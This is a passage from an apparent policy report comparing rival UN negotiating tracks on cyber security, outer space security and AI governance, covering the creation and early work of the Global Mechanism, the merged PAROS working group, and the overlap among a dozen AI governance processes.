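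In autumn 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February, the First Committee again had two drafts before it. France and 73 other sponsors asked the UN's disarmament office to gather governments' views on how to build the Programme of Action. According to Mráz and Filipová, their text also provided for a separate conference in 2026 to establish the programme. Russia and 27 other sponsors wanted states to work out every proposal inside the OEWG, by consensus. The Assembly adopted both texts.

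| Year | Text sponsored by Russia (for–against–abstaining) | Text sponsored by the United States or France |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Create the first OEWG: 119–46–14 | Create a new GGE: 138–12–16 |
| 2020 | Create the second OEWG: 92–50–21 | Wait for both reports: 163–10–7 |
| 2021 | Joint text with the United States, adopted without a vote | The same joint text |
| 2022 | Settle all proposals in the OEWG: 112–52–8 | Develop the Programme of Action: 156–7–14 |

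By the same calculation as for 2018, at least 75 states voted for both texts in 2022, about two-thirds of those that supported Russia's. A government could reasonably vote for both if it wanted a permanent forum and also wanted the whole UN membership to design it in the OEWG, as eventually happened.

The 2022 resolutions nevertheless alarmed many delegations, because they could lead to two forums, one founded by a conference and the other growing out of the OEWG. At the OEWG's next session, in March 2023, Ireland, South Africa, India, Nicaragua and Russia were among those that called for a single process. By July, states had agreed by consensus that the future forum would be "single-track", permanent and led by states, and would report to the First Committee.

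Even after that agreement, the Assembly again adopted two texts by majority vote in late 2023. The French-led text provided for a permanent forum to start by 2026, and the Russian one supported the OEWG. By then the two sides were competing over the design of one forum rather than whether to have two.

### How the chair combined the proposals

Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador, chaired the second OEWG and put off the hardest questions. In 2022 states agreed only to keep exchanging views on a future forum. They settled its guiding principles in 2023 and most of its structure in 2024. That left the final year for the number of thematic groups, the rules for outside organisations and the forum's name. Gafoor issued a progress report each year, and each needed consensus. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, credits these reports with making the final report easier to adopt, because each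 built on the one before. A government that wanted to reopen a point in 2025 usually had to reopen a text it had already accepted.

He was also careful with names. "Programme of Action" and "OEWG" had each become associated with one camp, so a delegation that used either seemed to be taking sides. The 2024 report therefore used the phrase "open-ended action-oriented permanent mechanism", which drew on both names. In 2025 states settled on "Global Mechanism", followed by a subtitle that combined Russian and American wording, as the title of the 2021 joint resolution had.

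The last pressure on states to agree was the deadline, since the OEWG's mandate ended in 2025 and its final session closed on 11 July. Gafoor circulated his final text overnight and told delegates in the morning that he did not intend to reopen negotiations. In Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), he calls it a "very finely balanced package" and warns that each government will find something in it to dislike. Many governments did object to parts of the text, but none blocked it. The Arab Group regretted that it no longer included a dedicated space for international law, and that it contained neither a voluntary fund nor a fellowship programme for developing countries. Russia and its partners thought it put too much emphasis on carrying out old rules and too little on writing new ones. The United States formally dissociated itself from paragraphs that mentioned gender and the UN's development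 goals, a step that lets a state record its disagreement without blocking the text.

If the session had failed, both camps could have gone back to the First Committee, where each had already won majorities, and the result would probably have been two forums again. That prospect was worse for both camps than it had been in 2018. A Programme of Action without Russia and China would have had little influence on two of the governments its sponsors most wanted to hold to the norms. A Russian-backed forum without the United States and Europe could hardly have produced an effective treaty. Small delegations also did not want to staff both forums.

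Diplomatic fatigue probably helped, but it is hard to separate from these calculations. Every temporary group had to spend time debating its successor, which EU Cyber Direct argues repeatedly distracted delegations from the substance. There is better evidence that states wanted a single process, since states from every camp said so in the OEWG from 2023 on. That wish explains why they reached a settlement at all, and the chair's method and the deadline explain its form and timing.

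### What each side gave up

The Programme of Action's supporters wanted regular plenaries, or meetings of all member states, and smaller working groups on practical problems. Russia and several partners proposed a permanent OEWG that would meet only in plenary. After they accepted thematic groups in July 2024, states argued instead about what the groups should cover.

interface's *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, from a Berlin think tank, describes three positions in that last year. The EU and its allies wanted three groups on practical challenges: resilience, cooperation after incidents, and stability. Russia wanted one group for each of the framework's five topics, which critics thought would merely repeat the plenary. The African Group and others wanted groups on selected topics, such as international law or capacity-building. Gafoor at one point proposed a group on international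 law as part of a compromise, but some governments feared that Russia would use it to promote its proposed convention on information security. States finally settled on two groups.

| Question | Supporters of the Programme of Action | Russia and its partners | Agreed in 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who founds the forum? | A separate conference | The OEWG, by consensus | The OEWG, by consensus |
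| What is its main task? | Carrying out existing commitments | Developing new rules, including binding ones | Both |
| How does it meet? | Plenaries, working groups and review conferences | Plenaries only | Annual plenaries, two thematic groups, a review conference |
| What do the groups cover? | Three practical challenges | Each of the five topics | "Specific challenges" in one, capacity-building in the other |
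| Can a state exclude an outside organisation? | Many wanted a majority vote to settle disputes | Yes, by objecting | Yes, unless it withdraws its objection |

interface regards the structure as a notable success for the Western camp, and the third row supports this. The rules on decisions are closer to what Russia wanted. Canada and Chile led a group of 42 states that proposed making governments publish their reasons for excluding an organisation and letting a majority overrule them. Meyer reports that the idea failed against the same resistance that outside organisations had met from the start. Western governments also gave up the name of their proposal and the separate conference, while Russia gave up the plenary-only format and the prospect of a group devoted to new law. Both can still pursue their main aims, because the mandate covers the implementation of old rules and the development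 of new ones without ranking them.

### How the Global Mechanism works

The Assembly created the Global Mechanism in December 2025 by endorsing the OEWG's report. The Mechanism is a body of the Assembly, with the disarmament office as its secretariat, and works in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years, it holds a one-week plenary and a further week of meetings for its two thematic groups. A review conference takes place in the fifth year, which is 2030 for the first cycle. The conference can change how the Mechanism works, but the Mechanism continues without needing renewal. One chair serves for the first two years, another for the next two, and a third for the review conference.

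Two weeks of meetings a year is less than the second OEWG's three or so. The lighter schedule should help small missions, but it leaves less time for negotiation.

The plenary takes all decisions by consensus, and the thematic groups can only make recommendations. Delegates may join the groups' meetings online, which makes the meetings informal under UN practice. Supporters of the arrangement hope that diplomats will speak more freely and technically there than in plenary. But any member state can still block a group's December recommendations in the plenary the following July.

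A state can object to an outside organisation without explaining why, although the rules published by UNODA, the UN disarmament office, encourage states to object sparingly. The chair then has up to three months to consult. If the objection stands, the chair can ask states to admit the organisation anyway, but this requires consensus, so the objecting state can block it. According to EU Cyber Direct, states kept out 50 of the 92 organisations that applied in the first round, and many of those 50 run networks or respond to incidents. The chair's talks with the objecting governments did not change the outcome.

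### The first year

The forum held its first meeting on 30–31 March 2026. Russia first objected to how the UN had handled the nomination of the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador. States then elected her without a vote. Two other disputes took up much of the rest of the session.

One disagreement was about the agenda for the July meeting. López had organised it around the framework's five topics. Iran and Russia wanted it to cite the paragraph on the forum's scope in the 2024 agreement. The EU and Canada replied that singling out one paragraph would amount to renegotiating the agreement. The United States preferred to settle the agenda at the meeting.

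The other was about who would appoint the thematic groups' co-facilitators, the diplomats who run the meetings and pass recommendations to the plenary. López meant to choose them herself after consultations, with one from a developed and one from a developing country in each group. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* sets out the arguments. Most speakers on the subject supported her, including the EU, Japan, Nigeria and Egypt. Russia, Iran, China, Belarus, Nicaragua and Cuba insisted on approval by consensus. Russia pointed out that developed countries make up less than a fifth of the UN's membership but would get half the posts. Iran recalled that negotiators had removed a provision from an early draft of the OEWG's report that expressly let the chair appoint facilitators. This was a fair point, although removing the provision does not show that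 states agreed to forbid such appointments. The session ended with neither dispute settled.

At the first plenary, on 20–24 July, states adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027 without objection. Its main item cites the 2024 agreement, "including in particular paragraph 9", as Iran and Russia had wanted. López also got her co-facilitators, naming Australia and Egypt for the group on specific challenges, and Malaysia and the Netherlands for the one on capacity-building. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* records that delegations widely welcomed them, though some, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, still wanted a formal decision by all member states. Each camp thus won one of the two disputes, whether or not they had agreed to a trade.

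China made the fullest case against the chair's approach. Its delegate said that in nearly thirty years of UN cyber talks, nobody had appointed facilitators without consensus (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026, first-day transcript). He also objected to letting the chair choose topics by their apparent popularity, which he compared to replacing consensus with a vote. Kiribati's delegate did not take sides on the appointments. She worried that the months before December would be "lost to procedure", harming the states least able to bear the lost time, and asked the forum to "consolidate before we expand".

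Russia still stressed the need for legally binding agreements, according to NAIIS, a Russian information security association that took part in an online meeting before the plenary. NAIIS called progress towards binding obligations the forum's most important function, and wanted those obligations to draw on Russia's proposed convention. At the plenary, Russia also announced a more practical initiative, cyber exercises for developing countries under UN auspices.

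López closed the week by asking for flexibility. She promised to preserve consensus but said, according to the United Nations transcript, that it could not become "an endless negotiation over every word of an initial proposal". She then consulted states on topics, had the secretariat assemble a pool of experts, and sent out guiding questions in mid-November. The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. One will discuss emerging threats to critical infrastructure, and the other will discuss the basic skills and institutions that states need to protect it. This is close to Germany's request in July that both groups start from the same problem. Brazil had wanted the capacity-building group to set its own course.

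### Did the rivalry end?

The best evidence that competition forced a settlement is a change in Russia's position. When the second OEWG began in 2021, Russia wanted to keep using temporary groups. By March 2023, three months after 156 states had voted for the Programme of Action and seven against, it was speaking in favour of a permanent forum. The timing does not prove that the vote caused the shift, but Russia could no longer expect to prevent a permanent forum and could still influence its rules by helping to design it. The rival resolution had also requested a report from the disarmament office, which collected the views of about 40 states and gave the OEWG an organised list of options.

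The 2015 experts had recommended a regular dialogue with broad participation, so a permanent forum might have come about without any contest. But their recommendation had led to nothing by the time the Assembly split the talks in 2018. The pressure that finally led to one also differed from that of 2019–21, when two groups were meeting. Only one group met from 2021 to 2025, and the pressure came from rival plans for its successor and the threat of a second split.

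EU Cyber Direct is less hopeful about the result, because each state now has a de facto veto over the disagreements that the forum inherited. The forum also lacks the closing deadline that helped produce agreement in 2025. Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026) warns of similar paralysis if governments read consensus as unanimity on every detail. A single objection can already exclude an organisation, and 50 have been excluded this way.

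So far, though, objections have mostly delayed the forum's work rather than stopped it. López appointed the co-facilitators without a formal decision, and the governments that disagreed kept attending. That approach can settle who runs a meeting and what it discusses, but it cannot make the plenary adopt a recommendation. The first serious test will come in July 2027, when states consider what the thematic groups have produced.

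A state that stalls the Global Mechanism for long enough also runs a risk, because the other camp can respond by setting up a separate group. The commitment to a single track is political, so a majority in the First Committee can still create another cyber group at any time. Russia used that route in 2018 and 2020, and France and its partners were preparing to use it in 2022. Gafoor seems to have had this in mind on the day the OEWG finished, when he appealed to delegations to bring "just one single resolution" on the subject to the committee that autumn.

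## Rival UN processes on outer space security

In December 2023 the General Assembly authorised two competing open-ended groups on space security, one favoured by Western governments and the other by Russia and China. It merged them a year later, before either had begun substantive work. By then the two camps had spent several years setting up groups and blocking each other's reports, so space is a second case in which to look for forum shopping, weaker norms and productive competition. It is useful because the camps had swapped the formats they backed on cyber security, with Britain sponsoring an open group and Russia and China sponsoring a small group of experts.

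### Behaviour or weapons

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from space, but governments have struggled to agree on further limits. The UN has worked on the problem since 1978 under the heading "prevention of an arms race in outer space", or PAROS. Russia and China want a treaty banning all weapons in space and any use of force there. Western governments prefer rules on how states behave, such as one against blowing up satellites in tests that scatter debris, and would accept voluntary rules.

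One reason to regulate behaviour is that nobody has found a good definition of a space weapon. *The History of PAROS* (Reitmann 2025) gives the example of a debris-removal spacecraft whose robotic arm could also break another country's satellite. Any satellite can ram another. A ban on weapons would also miss hostile acts that need no weapon in orbit, such as the Russian cyberattack on the KA-SAT satellite network in February 2022, which interrupted the control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Supporters of a treaty answer that rules on behaviour would let states put weapons in orbit as long as they handled them carefully, and that only a binding ban can stop such weapons from spreading.

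National interests explain much of the dispute. *A Results-Oriented and Form-Flexible Approach to PAROS* (Reitmann, 2025) traces Russia's position to American plans in the 1980s for interceptors in orbit that would destroy nuclear missiles soon after launch. If such interceptors worked, Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons would deter the United States less. The United States wants to stay free to improve its missile defences. The issue became urgent again in January 2025, when President Trump ordered a missile defence system, now called Golden Dome, that is to include interceptors in space. According to *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026), a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, this would be the first open deployment of weapons in orbit by any state.

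The split produced rival resolutions as early as 1981. The Soviet Union and its supporters asked the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, for a treaty against stationing weapons of any kind in space. Western states asked it for an agreement focused on anti-satellite weapons. The Conference took three years to decide whether to negotiate or only hold a general discussion. It chose discussion and set up a committee, which met from 1985 to 1994 without even agreeing that an arms race was looming.

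### A draft treaty and a code of conduct

Russia and China presented the outline of a treaty in 2002, a full draft in 2008 and a revision in 2014. The draft treaty, known as the PPWT, would bar its parties from placing weapons in outer space and from using or threatening force against objects there. The United States, EU members and others object that the draft has no system for checking compliance and leaves the matter to a possible later protocol. They also object that it does not ban ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, which China, India, Russia and the United States have all tested. Russia and China reply that the ban on force would cover an attack with such a missile. However, it would not clearly cover tests, which also do harm. When Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a 2021 test, it left more than 1,500 pieces of debris.

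The European Union proposed a voluntary code of conduct in 2008, hoping that governments would agree more quickly to a text without legal force. In 2012 the Obama administration announced that it would not sign, under pressure from senators who opposed any limit on American military power in space. Russia and China also opposed the code, although its commitment not to damage space objects resembled the ban on force in their own draft. They objected partly because the EU was running the talks outside the UN. Other governments complained that the EU had consulted them late. The EU held its last consultations in 2015.

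Both camps supported a GGE on confidence-building, which reported by consensus in 2013. Its 15 experts recommended steps that are useful with or without a treaty, such as announcing launches in advance and letting other governments visit launch sites. A second group, which considered what a treaty might contain, failed in 2019. According to Reitmann, the United States feared that accepting the report would make it look ready to negotiate from the Russian-Chinese draft. No rival UN group was dealing with the question in either period, so space offers two cases of a single track, and only the one on an uncontroversial subject succeeded.

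| Years | Body | Main sponsors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–94 | Committee of the Conference on Disarmament | Compromise between the camps | No agreement on new rules |
| 1991–93 | GGE on confidence-building | General Assembly | Study completed |
| 2012–13 | GGE on confidence-building | Both camps | Consensus report |
| 2018–19 | GGE on elements of a treaty | China and Russia | No report; United States objected |
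| 2022–23 | OEWG on reducing space threats | Britain | No report; Russia objected |
| 2018–23 | UN Disarmament Commission, on confidence-building | China, Russia and the United States | Consensus recommendations |
| 2023–24 | GGE on elements of a treaty | China and Russia | Consensus report, with a reservation |
| 2025–28 | OEWG on PAROS "in all its aspects" | Seven states, led by Brazil and Egypt | Recommendations due in 2028 |

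### The open group of 2022–23

Britain began promoting "responsible behaviours" in space in 2020, and the Assembly created an OEWG on the subject at the end of 2021. The group was to map the existing rules, reach a common view of the threats, and suggest norms to reduce those threats. Britain argued that some threats called for binding rules and others for voluntary ones, so governments did not have to choose one approach for every threat. This appealed to developing countries that were tired of the quarrel between the major powers. Peru, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates were among the newer space actors that made submissions.

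In April 2022, weeks before the first meeting, the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles launched from the ground at satellites. Thirty-eight countries had made the same pledge by May 2025, but Russia, China and India, the only other countries that have tested such weapons, had not. The United States gave up little, since it had last tested one in 2008 and already trusted the technology. The pledge does not cover weapons in orbit or the use of the missiles, but it sets a clear rule against an act that other countries can see.

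The OEWG ended in September 2023 without a report. Project Ploughshares' *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats* (2025) records that Russia blamed this on the concept of responsible behaviour, which it considered fatally flawed. Several countries partly shared this concern, because "responsible" has no fixed definition and a government could use it simply to condemn its rivals. Most states nevertheless thought the discussions had gone well. The chair issued a summary under his own authority.

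Russia's refusal is a more likely example of harmful forum shopping than anything on record in the cyber groups. Russia already had another forum when it rejected the OEWG's report, because in 2022 it and China had persuaded the Assembly to authorise a new GGE on their preferred subject, elements of a treaty. It also had a reason not to accept both texts, since critics, including Russia, argued that a framework of voluntary norms would undercut the goal of a treaty. A report in one group might therefore have damaged Russia and China's prospects in the other. The timing is consistent with forum shopping but does not establish Russia's motive. In 2019 the United States had refused a report it disliked without having another group to go to, and Russia might also have refused without one.

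### What the experts agreed in 2024

The new GGE had 24 members, mostly from countries with space programmes, and the same mandate as the group that had failed in 2019. In 2024 it adopted a report by consensus, which few had expected. The experts listed possible elements of a treaty, among them basic obligations, ways of verifying compliance and procedures for settling disputes. Several of the obligations they considered are rules of behaviour:

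- keeping an adequate distance from other countries' spacecraft, and notifying the operator of a close approach;
- not interfering with satellites that provide critical civilian services, where the interference could cause casualties on Earth;
- not endangering other spacecraft, for instance by creating debris on purpose.

They also discussed confidence-building, how to define key terms, and what existing principles of space law require. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 GA1Uni Study Guide* (2025), written for a model UN conference, reproduces a summary in which the group agrees that future work should cover "capabilities, activities and behaviours".

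The experts stated that their consensus on the report did not mean they agreed with all of it, and they presented it as a reference document for later talks. This probably removed the main American objection of 2019, since a government could now accept the report without accepting any particular element of a treaty. The two groups' results were also more alike than they look, since both were lists of ideas, though the open group's was in its chair's name and the expert group's members had agreed to publish theirs.

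Size alone does not explain why the experts succeeded, because the previous expert group failed with the same mandate. Sponsorship seems to have mattered more. Russia and China had sponsored the group and would have embarrassed themselves by blocking it, whereas Russia had no stake in the success of a British initiative. A smaller group may still have made it easier to draft the reservation that everyone could accept.

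The failed OEWG may also have helped the GGE. Wilton Park's *Past and future discussions on PAROS* (2025), from a conference that included many of the officials involved, notes that the GGE benefited from the earlier OEWG and that the GGE's report contains useful language on how different approaches complement one another. Participants were less pleased with the reservation, the absence of civil society and the number of states without a seat. Of the three verdicts, this is the best evidence in space for productive competition. Behavioural rules that Britain and its allies had promoted in the OEWG appeared in the GGE as possible treaty obligations. But some of these rules, such as notifying others of risky manoeuvres, also appear in older UN texts, so the overlap cannot be credited entirely to the OEWG.

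### One group with two agendas

While the experts were still at work, the Assembly approved two successors. Resolution 78/20 of 4 December 2023 provided for an OEWG on norms of behaviour, and resolution 78/238 of 22 December provided for another on measures that could lead to a treaty. Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Jordan, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa proposed replacing them with one group, and the Assembly agreed in December 2024. According to UNODA's *Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race*, the group may draw on both earlier resolutions and meets in Geneva for two five-day sessions each year from 2025 to 2028.

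The merger did not settle how much time each approach would get. Brazil later recalled that the negotiators had tried and failed to define specific questions for the group, and so had left its mandate broad. The dispute resumed at the two-day organisational meeting in February 2025, which ended without an agenda.

The group was supposed to begin substantive work in April. *Open in Name Only* (West, 2025) describes how Russia refused to treat the meeting as substantive until states had settled the agenda, the programme of work and the rules for observers. Its delegate said the meeting could not go ahead with the draft agenda, which was not the one Russia had expected. Some delegations would not adopt an agenda without a programme of work, and the group could not write a programme without an agenda. China supported Russia. Most other states thought the Assembly had already decided these matters,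 and Japan warned that letting a working group alter its mandate would set a dangerous precedent. Singapore, which was chairing the cyber talks at the time, called the single forum "vital". By the end of the week, states had tentatively agreed on the wording of an agenda but had adopted nothing.

States adopted the agenda and programme in July 2025 after another day of argument. They divided the work into a part on binding obligations and a part on voluntary measures, a division that many had opposed in April. Samson and West (2025), in *Space Security in Geneva*, point out that several topics now appear in both parts, including the destruction of satellites and the protection of services that civilians depend on. They see some value in the duplication because it keeps both camps in the talks and might lead governments to connect the two kinds of rule. More than 50 states spoke that week,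 but the American delegation said almost nothing and nobody mentioned Golden Dome by name.

Procedure took up eight of the twelve days of meetings scheduled in 2025: the two in February, five in April and one in July. Diplomats may have made progress in private, but the loss is still large, because the group has only 40 days of substantive sessions in its whole term and procedure had now used up six of them.

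**Access for outside organisations.** Under the Assembly's decision, organisations with consultative status at the UN may attend, speak and submit papers, while others may take part if no state objects. The compromise of July 2025 was narrower, as observers needed advance approval and could make only a single statement, on the last day. One state anonymously vetoed the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. Few organisations thought the trip worthwhile, and only the International Committee of the Red Cross spoke. Samoa objected that small delegations like its own depend on outside expertise, so restrictions that look neutral can weaken the states with the fewest staff. By contrast, Russia and China had helped organise a workshop with non-governmental organisations before the first meeting of their own expert group of 2018–19. Reitmann notes that in more recent talks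 both have strongly opposed civil society's participation.

The third session, on 6–10 July 2026, went better. States had re-elected the chair, and on the opening day they were already debating the deliberate destruction of spacecraft, as a statement by Iran's Permanent Mission in Geneva (2026) shows. The Secure World Foundation, an American organisation, was able to address the group on the last day. It noted in its *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) that many delegations had supported sharing information and several wanted to protect satellites essential to civilians and humanitarian work. The experts of 2024 had considered a similar obligation, so the idea of protecting these satellites now has support in both approaches.

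Two papers from that week are the clearest signs of convergence, though neither came from one of the three powers whose agreement matters most. VCDNP's *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026) describes Pakistan's draft of the group's recommendations. Pakistan advocates a treaty, but its draft included text for voluntary norms as well as treaty obligations. Canada, which usually favours voluntary norms, explored a treaty against destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Other countries can observe such tests and so could verify a ban, which avoids one of the standard objections to the Russian-Chinese draft. Canada's representative compared the idea to the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, which also covered less than its supporters had first wanted.

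The fourth session ran from 23 to 27 November 2026. Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), which summarises reporting by Breaking Defense, says that two years of talks had arguably produced very little. Jessica West of Project Ploughshares told the outlet that the opponents appeared to be living in two different worlds. Outside the talks, Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) reports that on 5 December the US commander in the Indo-Pacific accused China of using a weapon from space for the first time and trying to hide it. The US Air Force secretary confirmed that the United States had also tested weapons in space.

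### How space differs from cyber

Space already had binding law, including the Outer Space Treaty and conventions on rescuing astronauts, liability for damage and registering spacecraft. The cyber groups had general international law and 11 voluntary norms. A majority in the General Assembly can publish an edited list of voluntary norms, as it did with the cyber rules in 2018, but it cannot rewrite a treaty, so there is little evidence of norm dilution in space. The 2013 report on confidence-building also remains a common reference point for space. States in the Disarmament Commission added to it in 2023, for instance by recommending national points of contact for notices of risky manoeuvres.

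Existing law is still open to reinterpretation. In July 2025 Russia suggested that the article of the Outer Space Treaty that applies international law to space holds only in peacetime, which would exclude the law of war. Russia and China say that discussing this law in the PAROS talks could legitimise fighting in space. Yet their experts accepted an answer to almost the same objection in the 2021 cyber GGE. Their stance therefore looks more like a choice specific to space than a general principle, perhaps because commercial satellites have become so useful in war. Russia and Iran also argued at the July 2025 session that satellites supporting military operations could be lawful targets. Britain, Austria and Canada replied that in that case the law of war would protect civilians from the effects of an attack.

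The cyber tracks differed mainly in membership, but the space tracks differed in subject as well. This gave the rival camps more to disagree about, because each suspected that progress in the other's group would come at its own expense. In theory, the difference in subject should have made it easier to divide the work, with one group writing norms and the other a treaty.

Russia had attacked the cyber GGE as an exclusive club, but on space it sponsored a small expert group and blocked the open group's report. Western governments also switched, favoring the expert group on cyber and the open group on space. Both camps evidently care less about the format than about the text they expect it to produce. This supports the critics' view that states choose forums strategically, though it does not prove that the choice harmed either set of talks.

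The two mergers also had different causes. In cyber, states spent years designing a permanent forum inside an existing group, under a deadline and the threat of a second split. In space, seven states from outside the Western camp intervened before the rival groups had started work. West counts 174 countries that supported the single forum. The early merger spared small missions from having to staff both groups, a burden that Reitmann considers one of the main harms of rival bodies. But governments had agreed only to meet as one group, not on how to divide the agenda, and Russia could use the need for consensus to reopen the question.

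The cyber talks have produced three consensus reports since 2021 and a permanent forum, while the merged space group has produced an agenda, a programme of work and a few draft texts. The gap is partly a matter of time, since the space group's recommendations are not due until mid-2028. It also reflects the great powers' positions, which no merger could change. In November 2025 the United States and Israel were the only states to vote against the Assembly's annual resolution on PAROS, which the United States opposed because the text mentions the Russian-Chinese draft treaty. The space group has four sessions left, or 20 days of meetings, and VCDNP welcomed Pakistan's early draft because it gives delegations more time to negotiate the recommendations.

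## The AI governance tracks now running, and where they overlap

At the UN General Assembly's annual leaders' debate in September 2026, 128 delegations spoke about AI, compared with five in 2022. More delegations raised AI than climate change, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Governments discuss AI in about a dozen processes, roughly half of them outside the UN.

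### Who is discussing what

Within the UN, AI governance is divided mainly between civilian and military uses. In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports. The Scientific Panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's effects. The Global Dialogue brings together governments, companies, academics and civil society to discuss governance. The Assembly created both without a vote, but when it approved the Panel's members in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against.

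The First Committee handles military AI, and the Netherlands and South Korea have sponsored a resolution on it there every year since 2024. Their 2025 text set up three days of informal exchanges, held in Geneva in June 2026, which UNODA lists as open to every state and to industry, academia and civil society. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the United States did not attend and that Russia's representative adamantly opposed any binding measures. Participants largely agreed that more talks would be useful. The 2026 resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, and 171 states voted for it in the First Committee on 30 October, according to Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*.

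Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without human intervention, have a separate track in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The CCW's working body on LAWS is called a Group of Governmental Experts, like the cyber GGE, but it is much more open because any of the treaty's 128 parties can take part. The General Assembly passes its own yearly resolution on the same weapons.

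Outside the UN, governments have held four general AI summits since 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, in The Hague in 2023. In 2024, the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty on AI and human rights that countries outside Europe may join. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai.

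Two more processes began in the autumn of 2026. In September, the United States and China announced a bilateral dialogue with a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported that month. In November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

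| Track | Mandate | Members | Decision rule | Output so far | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Summarise evidence on civilian AI | 40 experts | Does not negotiate | Yearly report to the Dialogue | 2027 Dialogue |
| Global Dialogue | Discuss civilian AI governance | All UN members, with outside groups | Discussion, summarised by co-chairs | First meeting, Geneva, July 2026 | New York, 2027 |
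| Russian draft in the Second Committee | UN role in civilian AI and development | All UN members | Majority | Approved 79–57–47, November 2026 | Plenary, December 2026 |
| Dutch-Korean resolution | Military AI in general | All UN members | Majority for the resolution | Exchanges in June 2026; 171 votes in October | "Structured dialogue" |
| LAWS in the CCW | "Elaborate" an instrument | 128 parties | Consensus | Agreed expert text, September 2026 | Sessions in 2027 and 2028 |
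| LAWS in the Assembly | Press the CCW to negotiate | All UN members | Majority | 163–5–9, October 2026 | First Committee, autumn 2027 |
| AI summits | AI safety, investment and development | Invited governments and companies | Voluntary signature | Declarations since 2023 | Switzerland, 2027 |
| REAIM | Responsible military AI | Invited governments and outside groups | Voluntary signature | Summits in 2023, 2024 and 2026 | – |
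| Council of Europe convention | AI, human rights and democracy | States that ratify | Binding on parties | Treaty text, 2024 | – |
| China's proposed organisation | AI cooperation and development | States that join | – | Proposal, July 2025 | – |
| Paris Call | Testing and incident alerts | Six countries, ten companies | Voluntary signature | Text of November 2026 | No deadlines |
| US-China dialogue | AI risks and incidents | Two governments | Mutual agreement | Announced September 2026 | – |

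Some of these are only loosely tracks. The Paris Call has signatories but no reporting date, and the Russian draft is a single resolution meant to influence two other tracks. Membership also varies far more than it did between the two cyber groups. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly from the Global South, had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives. Moving a subject from the UN to a summit can exclude those governments from the negotiations.

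### Three kinds of overlap

The UN cyber groups of 2019–21 worked on nearly the same questions and had rival sponsors. Few pairs of AI tracks overlap that closely. Sorting the AI tracks by question and sponsor shows which overlaps could cause similar trouble and which only add to the number of tracks.

**Rival sponsors are most likely to take up the same question in civilian AI governance.** China's proposed organisation would cover some of the same ground as the Global Dialogue and the AI summits. China also says it wants the UN at the centre, a position Mills finds in its "Xiong'an Vision" of October 2026. The proposal is compatible with that position if the new organisation only helps countries carry out what the UN has agreed. If it develops its own rules, with its own members and staff, it could become a rival to the Dialogue.

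Rival sponsors sometimes accept each other's texts, however, as the United States and China did in 2024 while competing for leadership. The United States led the first Assembly resolution on AI that March, and 123 countries co-sponsored it, including China, according to the British newspaper the Morning Star. In July, China led a resolution on helping developing countries build expertise in AI, which the United States supported. The Assembly adopted both without a vote.

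**Some tracks address the same question at different levels.** The two LAWS tracks are the clearest example. The CCW's parties work on a text, and the Assembly, which has more members and can decide by majority, tells them how urgent it considers the work. The REAIM summits and the Dutch-Korean resolution are related in a similar way. The same two governments started both, and they can try out ideas with willing states at the summits before taking them to the whole UN.

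A level can also be a narrower part of a subject, such as autonomous weapons or the control of nuclear weapons within military AI. In 2025 the Assembly also adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, although Nguyen, writing for the South Korean government's website, calls the Dutch-Korean text the only UN resolution of its kind. The US Treasury Secretary said in November 2026 that the leaders of the United States and China had agreed in bilateral talks that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this.

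Levels can support one another, as when a general resolution keeps up pressure on a slow negotiation. But a state that dislikes a proposal at one level can also make the excuse that the matter belongs at the other, and then block it there.

Some of the tracks address different questions. The Council of Europe's treaty excludes national defence, so it barely overlaps with the talks on autonomous weapons. The Paris Call deals with how companies test their models and report incidents, which neither the CCW nor the Dutch-Korean resolution covers. Such tracks are unlikely to produce contradictory rules, and a government gains little by playing one off against another. Taking part in them still requires staff and travel money, which small missions lack. That burden already affects votes, as Zambia showed in the Second Committee.

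### The Russian draft in the Second Committee

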